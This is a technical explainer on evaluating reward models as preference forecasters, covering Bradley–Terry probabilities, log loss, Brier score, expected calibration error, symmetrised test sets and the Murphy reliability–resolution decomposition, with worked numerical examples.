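# Proper scoring rules and the calibration–sharpness decomposition for reward models

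## How a reward model predicts preferences

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response. Developers train it on choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train another model or select among that model's outputs. The difference between two scores converts into a probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. A reward model is therefore a forecaster, so the methods that statisticians and meteorologists developed for grading forecasts apply to it. The main methods are proper scoring rules, which penalize a stated probability so that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states its true belief. Some of these penalties split into parts, one for how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies and another for how well the forecasts distinguish between cases.

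Developers use reward models mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, an optimisation algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers prefer to use a program that checks the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, points out that such a program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder to exploit. Developers still use learned reward models for tasks that no program can check,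 such as judging whether an answer is helpful.

Errors in the reward model carry over into what the language model learns to do. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, surveys methods that use these estimates to limit the effect of such errors. Some methods penalise or discard responses whose scores are uncertain; others prioritise uncertain pairs of responses for human labelling. All of them assume that the estimated uncertainty is higher where the reward model is more likely to be wrong.

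### From two scores to a probability

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response someone chose. The chooser is often a paid rater, but may be an expert or another AI system. Public datasets contain from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand pairs.

A reward model usually consists of a language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. It scores each response separately. To get from two scores to a probability, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that the first beats the second is its share of the two strengths together. In a reward model the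 strength is e raised to the power of the score. If s₁ and s₂ are the scores, the preference probability is

P(first preferred) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

The second form, which follows on dividing top and bottom by e^s₁, is the logistic function of the difference between the scores.

Suppose a user asks why sunsets are red, and the reward model scores one answer 2.3 and another 1.2. The difference is 1.1, and e^1.1 is about 3, so the first answer has about three times the strength of the second. Its preference probability is therefore about 3/4, or 0.75. Swapping the answers changes the difference to −1.1 and the probability to about 0.25. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

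Adding 10 to both scores does not change the predicted preference probability, because the formula uses only their difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives this as the reason a reward model's output is not a calibrated probability. The argument applies to a single score, which has no meaning on its own, but not to the preference probability, which has a definite meaning. Comparing that probability with raters' choices shows whether it is calibrated.

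Multiplying the scores, by contrast, changes the predicted probability. If both scores double, to 4.6 and 2.4, the first answer still scores higher, but its probability of being preferred rises from 0.75 to 0.90. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still give the wrong probabilities.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising log loss, a proper scoring rule. Training therefore fits the probabilities, although most users later look only at the scores. The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about people. For instance, it implies that if A beats B with probability 0.75 and B beats C with probability 0.75, then A beats C with probability 0.90, but human raters need not behave that way. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation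 to a complicated process and does not claim that human values lie on a single scale.

### Picks, labels and the truth

The reward model's pick is the response with the higher score. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to that pick, from 0.5 (complete uncertainty) to 1 (certainty). In the sunset example, the pick is the first answer and the confidence is 0.75, regardless of the order in which the two answers are presented. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the pick matches the recorded choice. *RewardUQ* counts tied scores as incorrect.

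A reward model can predict the rater label correctly and still be wrong about the ground truth. The rater label is the choice made by the person or AI who compared the responses, and the ground truth is which response is in fact better or correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference data are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, so reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites rater agreement rates of 76% for comparisons of summaries and 73% for responses to general instructions.

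A probability near 0.5 is not necessarily a defect in a reward model. If raters split evenly over a pair of responses, 0.5 is the correct forecast of what the next rater will choose, and further training cannot improve on it. A reward model can make an error in predicting what raters will prefer or in identifying the better response. If nine in ten raters prefer a fluent answer with a false date to a clumsy answer with the true one, a reward model that gives the fluent answer a probability of 0.9 has forecast the raters' preferences perfectly but favored the wrong response.

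The two senses sometimes coincide by construction. Lambert describes pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem, with the correct one treated as chosen. For many other prompts, it is doubtful that there is any ground truth beyond what thoughtful people would say. Most published figures for reward models concern rater labels because those are what the datasets contain.

### Two rain forecasters

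Suppose it rains in a town on 24 of every 100 days. One forecaster looks up this average and announces a 24% chance of rain every morning. A second forecaster studies the sky. On 20 of the 100 days she announces an 80% chance, and it rains on 16 of them. On the other 80 days she announces a 10% chance, and it rains on 8 of them.

Both forecasters are calibrated, meaning that when they gave a certain chance of rain, it rained about that often. But only the second forecaster helps you decide when to carry an umbrella. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains that calibration concerns how many events will occur, not which ones. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces this point to work by Morris DeGroot, Stephen Fienberg and Philip Dawid around 1980. Thies, Bengs and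 colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, apply the same definition of calibration to preferences, so that among pairs with a preference probability of 0.8, raters should choose the first response four times in five.

The second forecaster's announcements are also sharper, meaning that they spread further from the overall average of 24%. Sharpness alone takes no skill. A third forecaster could pick 20 days at random, announce 80% on those and 10% on the rest, and be as sharp as the second. It would rain on roughly a quarter of the days in each group, so the announcements would be worthless. Unlike the third forecaster, the second has resolution, meaning that the observed frequency of rain differs between her groups of days.

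Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a starker case to separate the two skills. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. One who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is not, but he has sorted the days perfectly, and replacing his 75% with 100% and his 25% with 0% after the fact would make his forecasts calibrated too. Relabelling can't help the first forecaster tell the days apart, because he gives them all the same forecast. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that some procedures produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration is weak evidence of expertise.

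### Why each pair enters the test set twice

Whether "the first response wins" is true of a preference pair depends on which response somebody has decided to call the first. Swapping them turns a label of 1 into 0 and a predicted probability of 0.75 into 0.25. In a rain forecast or a medical test, by contrast, the two outcomes are different in kind, so a false alarm and a missed illness are separate errors with separate rates. *RewardUQ* concludes that preference pairs have no positive or negative class, so the usual separate error rates all reduce to accuracy.

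The order of the responses matters because datasets generally store the chosen response first and the rejected one second, which is convenient for training. Shen and colleagues describe the problem this causes when calibration is computed directly from the stored pairs. The first response always wins, so the observed frequency is 1 in every group of predictions, whatever the model predicted, and only a model that gives the first response probability 1 on every pair can look calibrated.

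Their remedy is to symmetrise the test set by entering each pair in both orders, once with the chosen response first and outcome 1, and once with the rejected response first and outcome 0. A reward model that always gives its pick a probability of 0.75 and is right on 75 of 100 pairs is perfectly calibrated on this set, as the lower half of the table shows.

| Test set | Probability for the first response | Entries | First response won | Observed frequency | Gap |
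|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always first | 0.75 | 75 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Chosen response always first | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Both orders | 0.75 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Both orders | 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With the chosen response always first, the average gap over the 100 entries is 0.375, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence also makes this misleading figure look better. If the model's scores are doubled, it gives each pick a probability of 0.90 but is still right only three times in four. The average gap on the one-sided test set then falls to 0.30, while on the symmetrised set it rises from 0 to 0.15, as it should.

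An equivalent solution is to compare the model's confidence with how often its pick is right. Shen and colleagues note that the overall calibration error is the same either way; the only difference is that entering both orders spreads the predictions over the whole range from 0 to 1. Log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between probability and outcome) don't have this problem, because they score each pair separately and the score stays the same when the responses swap places and the outcome flips with them. The problem affects only measures that first group predictions, especially the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps in a table like the one above.

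Some researchers still use one-sided test sets. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models for simulated control tasks and always placed the preferred item second, so every label was 1. They say this is why their calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. Their calibration errors are valid if they compared confidence with the share of correct picks, which would also explain the half-range plots. If they instead used the probability of the preferred item, the errors mostly measure how far that probability fell short of 1.

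In a symmetrised test set, the first response wins exactly half the time. A reward model that gives 0.5 to every pair is therefore calibrated, like a forecaster who always announces the yearly average, but it never favors either response. Such a model is easy to detect from its accuracy.

The model in the table is calibrated and picks the right response three times in four. But its confidence is 0.75 on every pair, both the 75 it gets right and the 25 it gets wrong, so a developer can't use it to decide which pairs to send to a human rater. Another reward model with the same accuracy, and just as well calibrated, might have most of its wrong picks at confidences close to 0.5, where the developer could find them. Telling the two models apart therefore requires a further measure, one that shows whether a reward model is less confident on the pairs it gets wrong.

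## Log loss, Brier score and expected calibration error compared

If two calibrated reward models are equally accurate, log loss and the Brier score are both better for the model that is less confident on the pairs it ranks incorrectly. Expected calibration error (ECE) is zero for both models. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules and ECE is not, a distinction that goes back to an argument among weather forecasters.

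### What makes a scoring rule proper

Under some scoring schemes, a forecaster could do better by working out which forecast would score well than by studying the weather. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried about this, and in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) he proposed a penalty that would remove the incentive. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

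Brier's formula adds the squared difference for "rain" to the one for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. Most people now count only one of the two, which halves every score. In his example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. Telling the occasions apart therefore lowered the score by much more (0.23) than knowing the right average did (0.02).

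Log loss has a similar origin. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1951 lecture published in 1952, Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back at least to that paper and credit the word "proper" to Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968. Their report, published as a journal article in 2007, gives the general theory. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), proper scoring rules became a principled method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

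Let p be the probability a forecaster believes an event has, and q the probability the forecaster states. The expected penalty is p times the penalty if the event happens, plus (1 − p) times the penalty if it does not. A scoring rule is proper if no q gives a lower expected penalty than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher one.

Log loss charges −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its expected value and the derivative with respect to q are

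L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

For the Brier score they are

B(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

B′(q) = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p).

Both derivatives are negative when q < p, zero at q = p and positive when q > p. Each expected penalty therefore has its only minimum where the stated probability equals the true belief, so both rules are strictly proper.

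The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is linear in q. A forecaster who believes 0.75 therefore faces an expected penalty of 0.75 − 0.5q and minimises it by announcing 1. Lambert notes that, in training, maximising the average probability of the chosen responses is not the same as maximising the average of its logarithm. Maximising the average probability is equivalent to minimising the absolute difference, so it would push probabilities towards 0 and 1.

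Gneiting and Raftery classify accuracy as proper but not strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.75, stating 0.51 or 0.99 gives the same expected accuracy, because every stated probability above 0.5 leads to the same pick.

### The cost of misstating a probability

Subtracting the expected penalty of an honest forecast from that of a dishonest one gives the cost of stating q when the truth is p:

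Log loss: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Brier score: (q − p)².

The first expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard information-theoretic measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second follows from expanding B(q) to get (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

No forecaster can avoid the leftover term, p(1 − p). If raters split three to one over a pair, a perfect forecast of 0.75 still has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 and an expected log loss of 0.562. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which pairs it was computed on, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of cases. A reward model with a Brier score of 0.20 on pairs where raters nearly always agree may be a worse forecaster than one with 0.22 on pairs where they often split.

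The reward model from the earlier table picked correctly on 75% of pairs, with a confidence of 0.75 on every pair. The next table compares it with copies whose scores are doubled or tripled, and with a baseline that assigns 0.5 to every pair. ECE here is the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Forecaster | Confidence | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0 |
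| Original model | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Scores doubled | 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Scores tripled | 0.964 | 0.860 | 0.233 | 0.21 |

Log loss and the Brier score both rank the original model first. The tripled model scores worse than an uninformed forecast on log loss, but slightly better than one on the Brier score. The true probabilities get the best expected score under any strictly proper rule, but two such rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

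The disagreement arises because log loss and the Brier score weight decision thresholds differently. People who use a probability usually act on some threshold. For example, a developer might accept a reward model's pick only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. Mark Schervish proved in 1989, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that under mild conditions every proper rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. Log loss weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. Log loss therefore suits a developer who relies on very high confidences, while the Brier score suits one whose thresholds could lie anywhere.

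### Confident mistakes and mistaken labels

The two rules differ most on picks that are both confident and wrong.

| Confidence in the pick | Difference between the scores | Brier, pick right | Brier, pick wrong | Log loss, pick right | Log loss, pick wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |

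The Brier score can't exceed 1, so it penalizes a wrong pick at 0.99 almost as much as one at 0.999. Log loss has no upper limit. For a confident wrong pick, it nearly equals the difference between the two responses' reward scores, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't limit that difference.

Raters sometimes mislabel pairs, and a few such errors can dominate a comparison by log loss between two very confident models. Suppose raters mislabel 10 pairs out of 1,000, and a reward model gives the truly preferred response a probability of 0.999 every time. Its log loss is 0.070, nearly all of it from the 10 mislabelled pairs, and its Brier score is 0.010. If that probability rises to 0.999999, the log loss roughly doubles to 0.138 while the Brier score stays at 0.010.

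Log loss is working correctly here. One label in a hundred favors the worse response, so the correct forecast that a rater will choose the better one is 0.99, and log loss is lowest at exactly that value. Log loss penalizes the model because the model's probability describes which response is actually better, while the test set records which one raters chose.

One remedy is to account for labeling errors in the forecast. If p is the predicted probability that the first response is truly preferred, and a label flips with probability ε, the recorded label favors the first response with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses this idea in a training loss and lets the flipping probability vary from pair to pair. An earlier method, cDPO, uses one value for all pairs. With a fixed ε of 0.01, the predicted probability of any label can't fall below 0.01, so the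 log loss on a label can't exceed 4.61.

Mistaken labels also affect training. When the recorded winner of a pair has a predicted probability of only 0.01, the slope of log loss with respect to the score difference has size 0.99. The slope of the Brier score has size about 0.02, because the logistic curve is almost flat there. Log loss therefore corrects a confident error about fifty times as strongly, which helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong.

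*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward modelling as binary classification, which allows developers to use many other losses. The unsquared penalty is symmetric because its values under the two possible labels, 1 − q and q, always add up to 1. If labels flip at random at a fixed rate below one half, the best choice of q under this penalty stays the same. But the penalty is improper, so a developer who trains on it can no longer claim that the outputs are probabilities.

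Log loss has no upper bound, which causes a different problem when a model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for likelier answers. With log loss instead, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0. Reward models don't have this problem because they don't choose which pairs they judge.

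### How training on log loss can produce overconfidence

Developers train reward models on log loss, so log loss on held-out pairs is the model's validation loss, and most training software already records it. Log loss is strictly proper, which means its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. Reward models trained on it still come out overconfident because training minimises the average loss over a finite set of recorded choices, usually with one label per pair, rather than the expected loss.

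On a single labelled pair, log loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner probability 1, even if other raters would have split three to one. A large enough model can get close to this on every training pair. Once it scores every recorded winner above the loser, multiplying its scores by any number above 1 lowers the training loss further without changing which response it prefers in any pair.

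*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this in image classifiers. A 110-layer network was trained to sort pictures into 100 categories. Late in training, its log loss on test images got worse as its probabilities became less reliable, even though its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the highest accuracy may therefore keep an overconfident one.

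Reward models show a similar pattern. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) cites a 2022 observation by Long Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's held-out log loss can rise after one pass through the training data, so developers can generally train for only one pass. The paper explains this with an example of three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first has a 0.73 probability of beating the third. Whichever wins that single comparison, the best fit makes the gap between their scores infinite. If the third wins, which has a probability of 0.27, the fitted model ranks it above the best response with complete certainty.

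The Brier score would not prevent this, since its penalty on a lone comparison is also lowest at probability 1. It would limit the penalty on held-out pairs, where log loss can grow without bound. Zhu and colleagues instead replace the hard labels of 0 and 1 during training with softer ones based on the model's own predictions, which keeps rarely compared responses from getting extreme scores.

Other work on reward models describes the same tendency. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry training, and adds a penalty that keeps the best-fitting probability strictly between 0 and 1. In role-playing dialogue, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses varies widely, and *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that ignoring this variation encourages overfitting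 to noisy data.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) names model mismatch as another cause besides finite data, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities. One example is a Bradley–Terry model of raters whose choices don't fit on a single scale. More data of the same kind would not fix the mismatch.

A rise in held-out log loss shows that something has gone wrong, but not what. The scores may have grown too large, which a simple adjustment can fix, or the model may have become worse at distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

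### Expected calibration error

ECE measures only how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) trace it to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997 in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*. Guo and colleagues took the binned version from a 2015 paper by Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini and co-authors and used it as their main measure of calibration in neural networks.

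To compute it for a reward model, take the confidence in each pick and sort the pairs into M bins of equal width, often 10 or 15. In each bin, find the average confidence and the share of picks that match the rater label. ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total.

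Suppose a test set has 200 pairs, split into three bins. The first bin has 100 pairs with an average confidence of 0.60, and the model is right on 55 of them. The second has 60 pairs with an average confidence of 0.80, and the model is right on 42. The third has 40 pairs with an average confidence of 0.95, and the model is right on 36. The gaps between average confidence and accuracy are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the pairs gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.065.

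*RewardUQ* defines the ideal expected calibration error (ECE) using the true preference probability at each exact forecast value. Those probabilities are unknown, so it groups forecasts into bins to estimate the ECE. The estimate depends on the choice of bins and on the size of the test set, because a finite test set adds sampling error.

On a symmetrised test set, an odd number of bins can make ECE misleadingly low, because the middle bin straddles 0.5 and contains both orders of the same pair, so their gaps cancel. For example, if raters always agree and a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.501 on every pair, its ECE is 0.499 with 10 bins and 0 with 15. Using an even number of bins, or computing ECE from confidences, avoids the problem.

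### A perfect ECE from a constant forecast

A reward model that states 0.5 for every pair on a symmetrised test set is calibrated, so the ECE of its preference probabilities is exactly 0, whatever the raters chose. Its Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25 and its log loss is ln 2 = 0.693, which are the scores of a forecaster with no information. (If ECE comes from confidences instead, the result depends on how the software treats ties. It is 0 only if a tie counts as half right.)

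With unlimited data and no bins, an honest forecaster would also have an ECE of 0, the same as the constant forecast. On a finite test set, the constant forecast can have a lower ECE. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3 and a forecaster states each of them exactly. No two forecasts coincide, so without bins each forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The forecast therefore always differs from the observed frequency by at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to 0 on a large sample. ECE can thus penalise a forecaster for stating the true probabilities, which a proper scoring rule never does in expectation.

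They also prove that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the measured calibration error, whatever the outcomes. The result covers ECE and the other calibration measures known at the time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that a forecaster can game ECE without any labelled data. This is especially easy for reward models, because a constant forecast of 0.5 matches the average outcome in every symmetrised test set.

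Binned measures have the same weakness outside preference data. Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the model solving the problem will reach a correct final answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that binned measures can reward a predictor that returns the overall success rate for every input, because all its predictions share a bin and its calibration error is 0. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same objection for classifiers that ignore their inputs, though it still treats a very high ECE as a sign of inaccurate probabilities.

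Moving predictions slightly away from a constant 0.5 can change ECE drastically. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows this with a predictor that assigns 1/2 to two cases, then shifts those two predictions slightly apart. The same thing happens with the model that gives the preferred response 0.501. It picks correctly on every pair, and its Brier score of 0.249 and log loss of 0.691 are slightly better than those of the constant forecast, but its ECE, calculated from confidences, is 0.499. During training, a model's ECE can therefore get much worse as soon as the model begins to learn and its predictions move from 0.5 in the right direction.

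Hartline and colleagues constructed a calibration measure that honest forecasts minimise in expectation. It splits the predictions at a random threshold, sums the differences between probability and outcome on each side, and squares the two sums. It then divides by the squared number of predictions and averages over all thresholds. Its expected value is the same measure taken against the true probabilities, which is zero for an honest forecaster, plus a variance that no forecaster can influence, so forecasters have no incentive to misreport. However, a forecaster can't gain much on this measure by telling pairs apart. Any measure that goes to zero for calibrated forecasters on large test sets also goes to zero for one who always states the overall frequency, since that forecaster is calibrated.

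### What ECE is good for

ECE is easy to interpret. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that it always lies between 0 and 1 and measures distance from perfect calibration, while the size of a proper score is hard to interpret. An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 15 percentage points on average. A log loss of 0.655 is hard to interpret without knowing how much raters disagree.

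Expected calibration error (ECE) isolates miscalibration, which developers can correct by rescaling a reward model's scores. Two models can have the same Brier score of 0.21 but different ECEs. The first is right on 70% of pairs and always has a confidence of 0.70, so its ECE is 0. The second is right on 75% of pairs and always has a confidence of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.15. Halving the second model's scores lowers its confidence to 0.75 and its Brier score to 0.1875, without changing which response it prefers in any pair. Rescaling can't improve the first model's Brier score because its confidence already matches its accuracy.

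Halving the scores is an example of temperature scaling, which divides every score by one number fitted on held-out data. Guo and colleagues found that it was often the most effective way to recalibrate the networks they tested. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the score difference by a constant a and adds a second constant b before applying the logistic function. For preference pairs, b should be zero, since otherwise two responses with equal scores would not each get a probability of 0.5.

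Published ECEs may describe a model before or after recalibration, so anyone comparing them should check which. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's everyday interactions with AI systems, fits Platt scaling on half of a benchmark and measures ECE on the other half. Its ECEs therefore describe the recalibrated confidences and can't show whether the original score differences, read as Bradley–Terry probabilities, were overconfident.

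Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with observed frequencies, group by group, and advised the forecaster to adjust his scale. He added that a good match would not by itself establish how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. The Brier score reflects both the match and the spread of the forecasts, and splitting it into parts lets us measure each separately.

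## Splitting a score into reliability, resolution and outcome uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score of any set of forecasts splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a lower value is better, despite its name. Resolution is the variation in observed frequency between groups of forecasts, and it lowers the score. Outcome uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency. Many statisticians call reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination", as Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) do in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*.

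### Deriving the three terms

Suppose a forecaster uses only K different probabilities. Out of n forecasts, the forecaster gives the probability fₖ nₖ times, and the event happens in a fraction oₖ of those cases. The overall frequency of the event is ō.

Take one group of identical forecasts. Its average penalty follows from the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, with the observed frequency oₖ in place of the true probability:

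(fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group.

Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its size, gives reliability plus the average variance within groups. The meteorologist Frederick Sanders had stopped at this point in 1963; *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) sets out this two-part version. Murphy split the average variance again. The total variance of the outcomes is ō(1 − ō), and it always equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group frequencies. Hence

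Σ (nₖ/n) oₖ(1 − oₖ) = ō(1 − ō) − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)².

Substituting this gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The short algebra follows *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). According to Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Murphy's own derivation was much longer and relied on geometry and repeated quadratic equations. The identity holds however the forecasts and outcomes arise, but it requires forecasts that repeat. A reward model rarely gives two pairs exactly the same probability, so in practice people have to group similar predictions.

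### One hundred pairs by hand

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs. On 50 of them its confidence is 0.9 and its pick matches the rater label 40 times. On the other 50 its confidence is 0.6 and its pick matches 30 times. Entering each pair in both orders gives 200 entries in four groups.

| Probability for the first response | Entries | First response won | Observed frequency | Squared gap from the forecast | Squared distance from 0.5 |
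|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| All entries | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The bottom row gives a reliability of 0.005 and a resolution of 0.05. Outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Brier score should be 0.005 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.205. Scoring the pairs one by one gives the same result. Each of the 50 confident picks adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, for a total of 8.5. Each of the 50 hesitant picks adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong, for a total of 12. The sum is 20.5 over 100 pairs, an average of 0.205.

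Siegert points out that each term is also a difference between two Brier scores. Suppose the model scores 0.205. Recalibrating it perfectly means replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.1 becomes 0.2. This lowers the score to 0.200, and the drop of 0.005 is the reliability term. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.250, which is 0.050 worse than the recalibrated model, and that difference is the resolution term.

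Outcome uncertainty depends only on the test set, so no reward model can change it. A developer can usually reduce reliability after training by relabelling the groups. Resolution is harder to improve. Relabelling doesn't change it, because the same pairs stay together with the same observed frequencies. Merging groups can lower resolution but never raise it: if the model above stated 0.7 for every pick, its resolution would drop from 0.05 to 0.04. Raising resolution requires new information from the prompt or responses that separates pairs the model currently groups together. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) proves more generally that a forecast containing more information never has lower resolution.

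The decomposition explains why rescaling helped only one of the two earlier models that tied at a Brier score of 0.21. The model with a constant confidence of 0.70 has a reliability of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, while the one with a constant confidence of 0.90 has a reliability of 0.0225 and a resolution of 0.0625.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can't reveal such a difference in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three signals of a language model's confidence in its answers: stated confidence, behavioural consensus, and a measure taken from inside the network. Their ECEs were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, and the confidence interval for the difference between the best and worst included zero. Yet behavioural consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. These pooled figures cover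 different questions for each signal, which may explain part of the difference in resolution.

### Log loss and the general result

Log loss splits the same way, with different formulas for the terms. Outcome uncertainty becomes the entropy of the overall frequency,

H(ō) = −ō ln ō − (1 − ō) ln(1 − ō),

and the squared distances become Kullback–Leibler divergences. If D(o‖f) is the divergence given earlier, the cost in log loss of stating f when the frequency is o, then

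log loss = Σ (nₖ/n) D(oₖ‖fₖ) − Σ (nₖ/n) D(oₖ‖ō) + H(ō).

*Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* describes these terms as the information-theoretic counterparts of the Brier terms. For the same 100 pairs, the information-theoretic terms have the following values.

| Term | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.005 | 0.022 |
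| Resolution | 0.050 | 0.106 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Total score | 0.205 | 0.609 |

Under log loss, resolution is the mutual information between forecast and outcome, which is how much seeing the forecast reduces uncertainty about the label on average. On a symmetrised test set, each label has one bit of uncertainty (0.693 nats). After recalibration, the model's probabilities remove about 0.15 bits of it.

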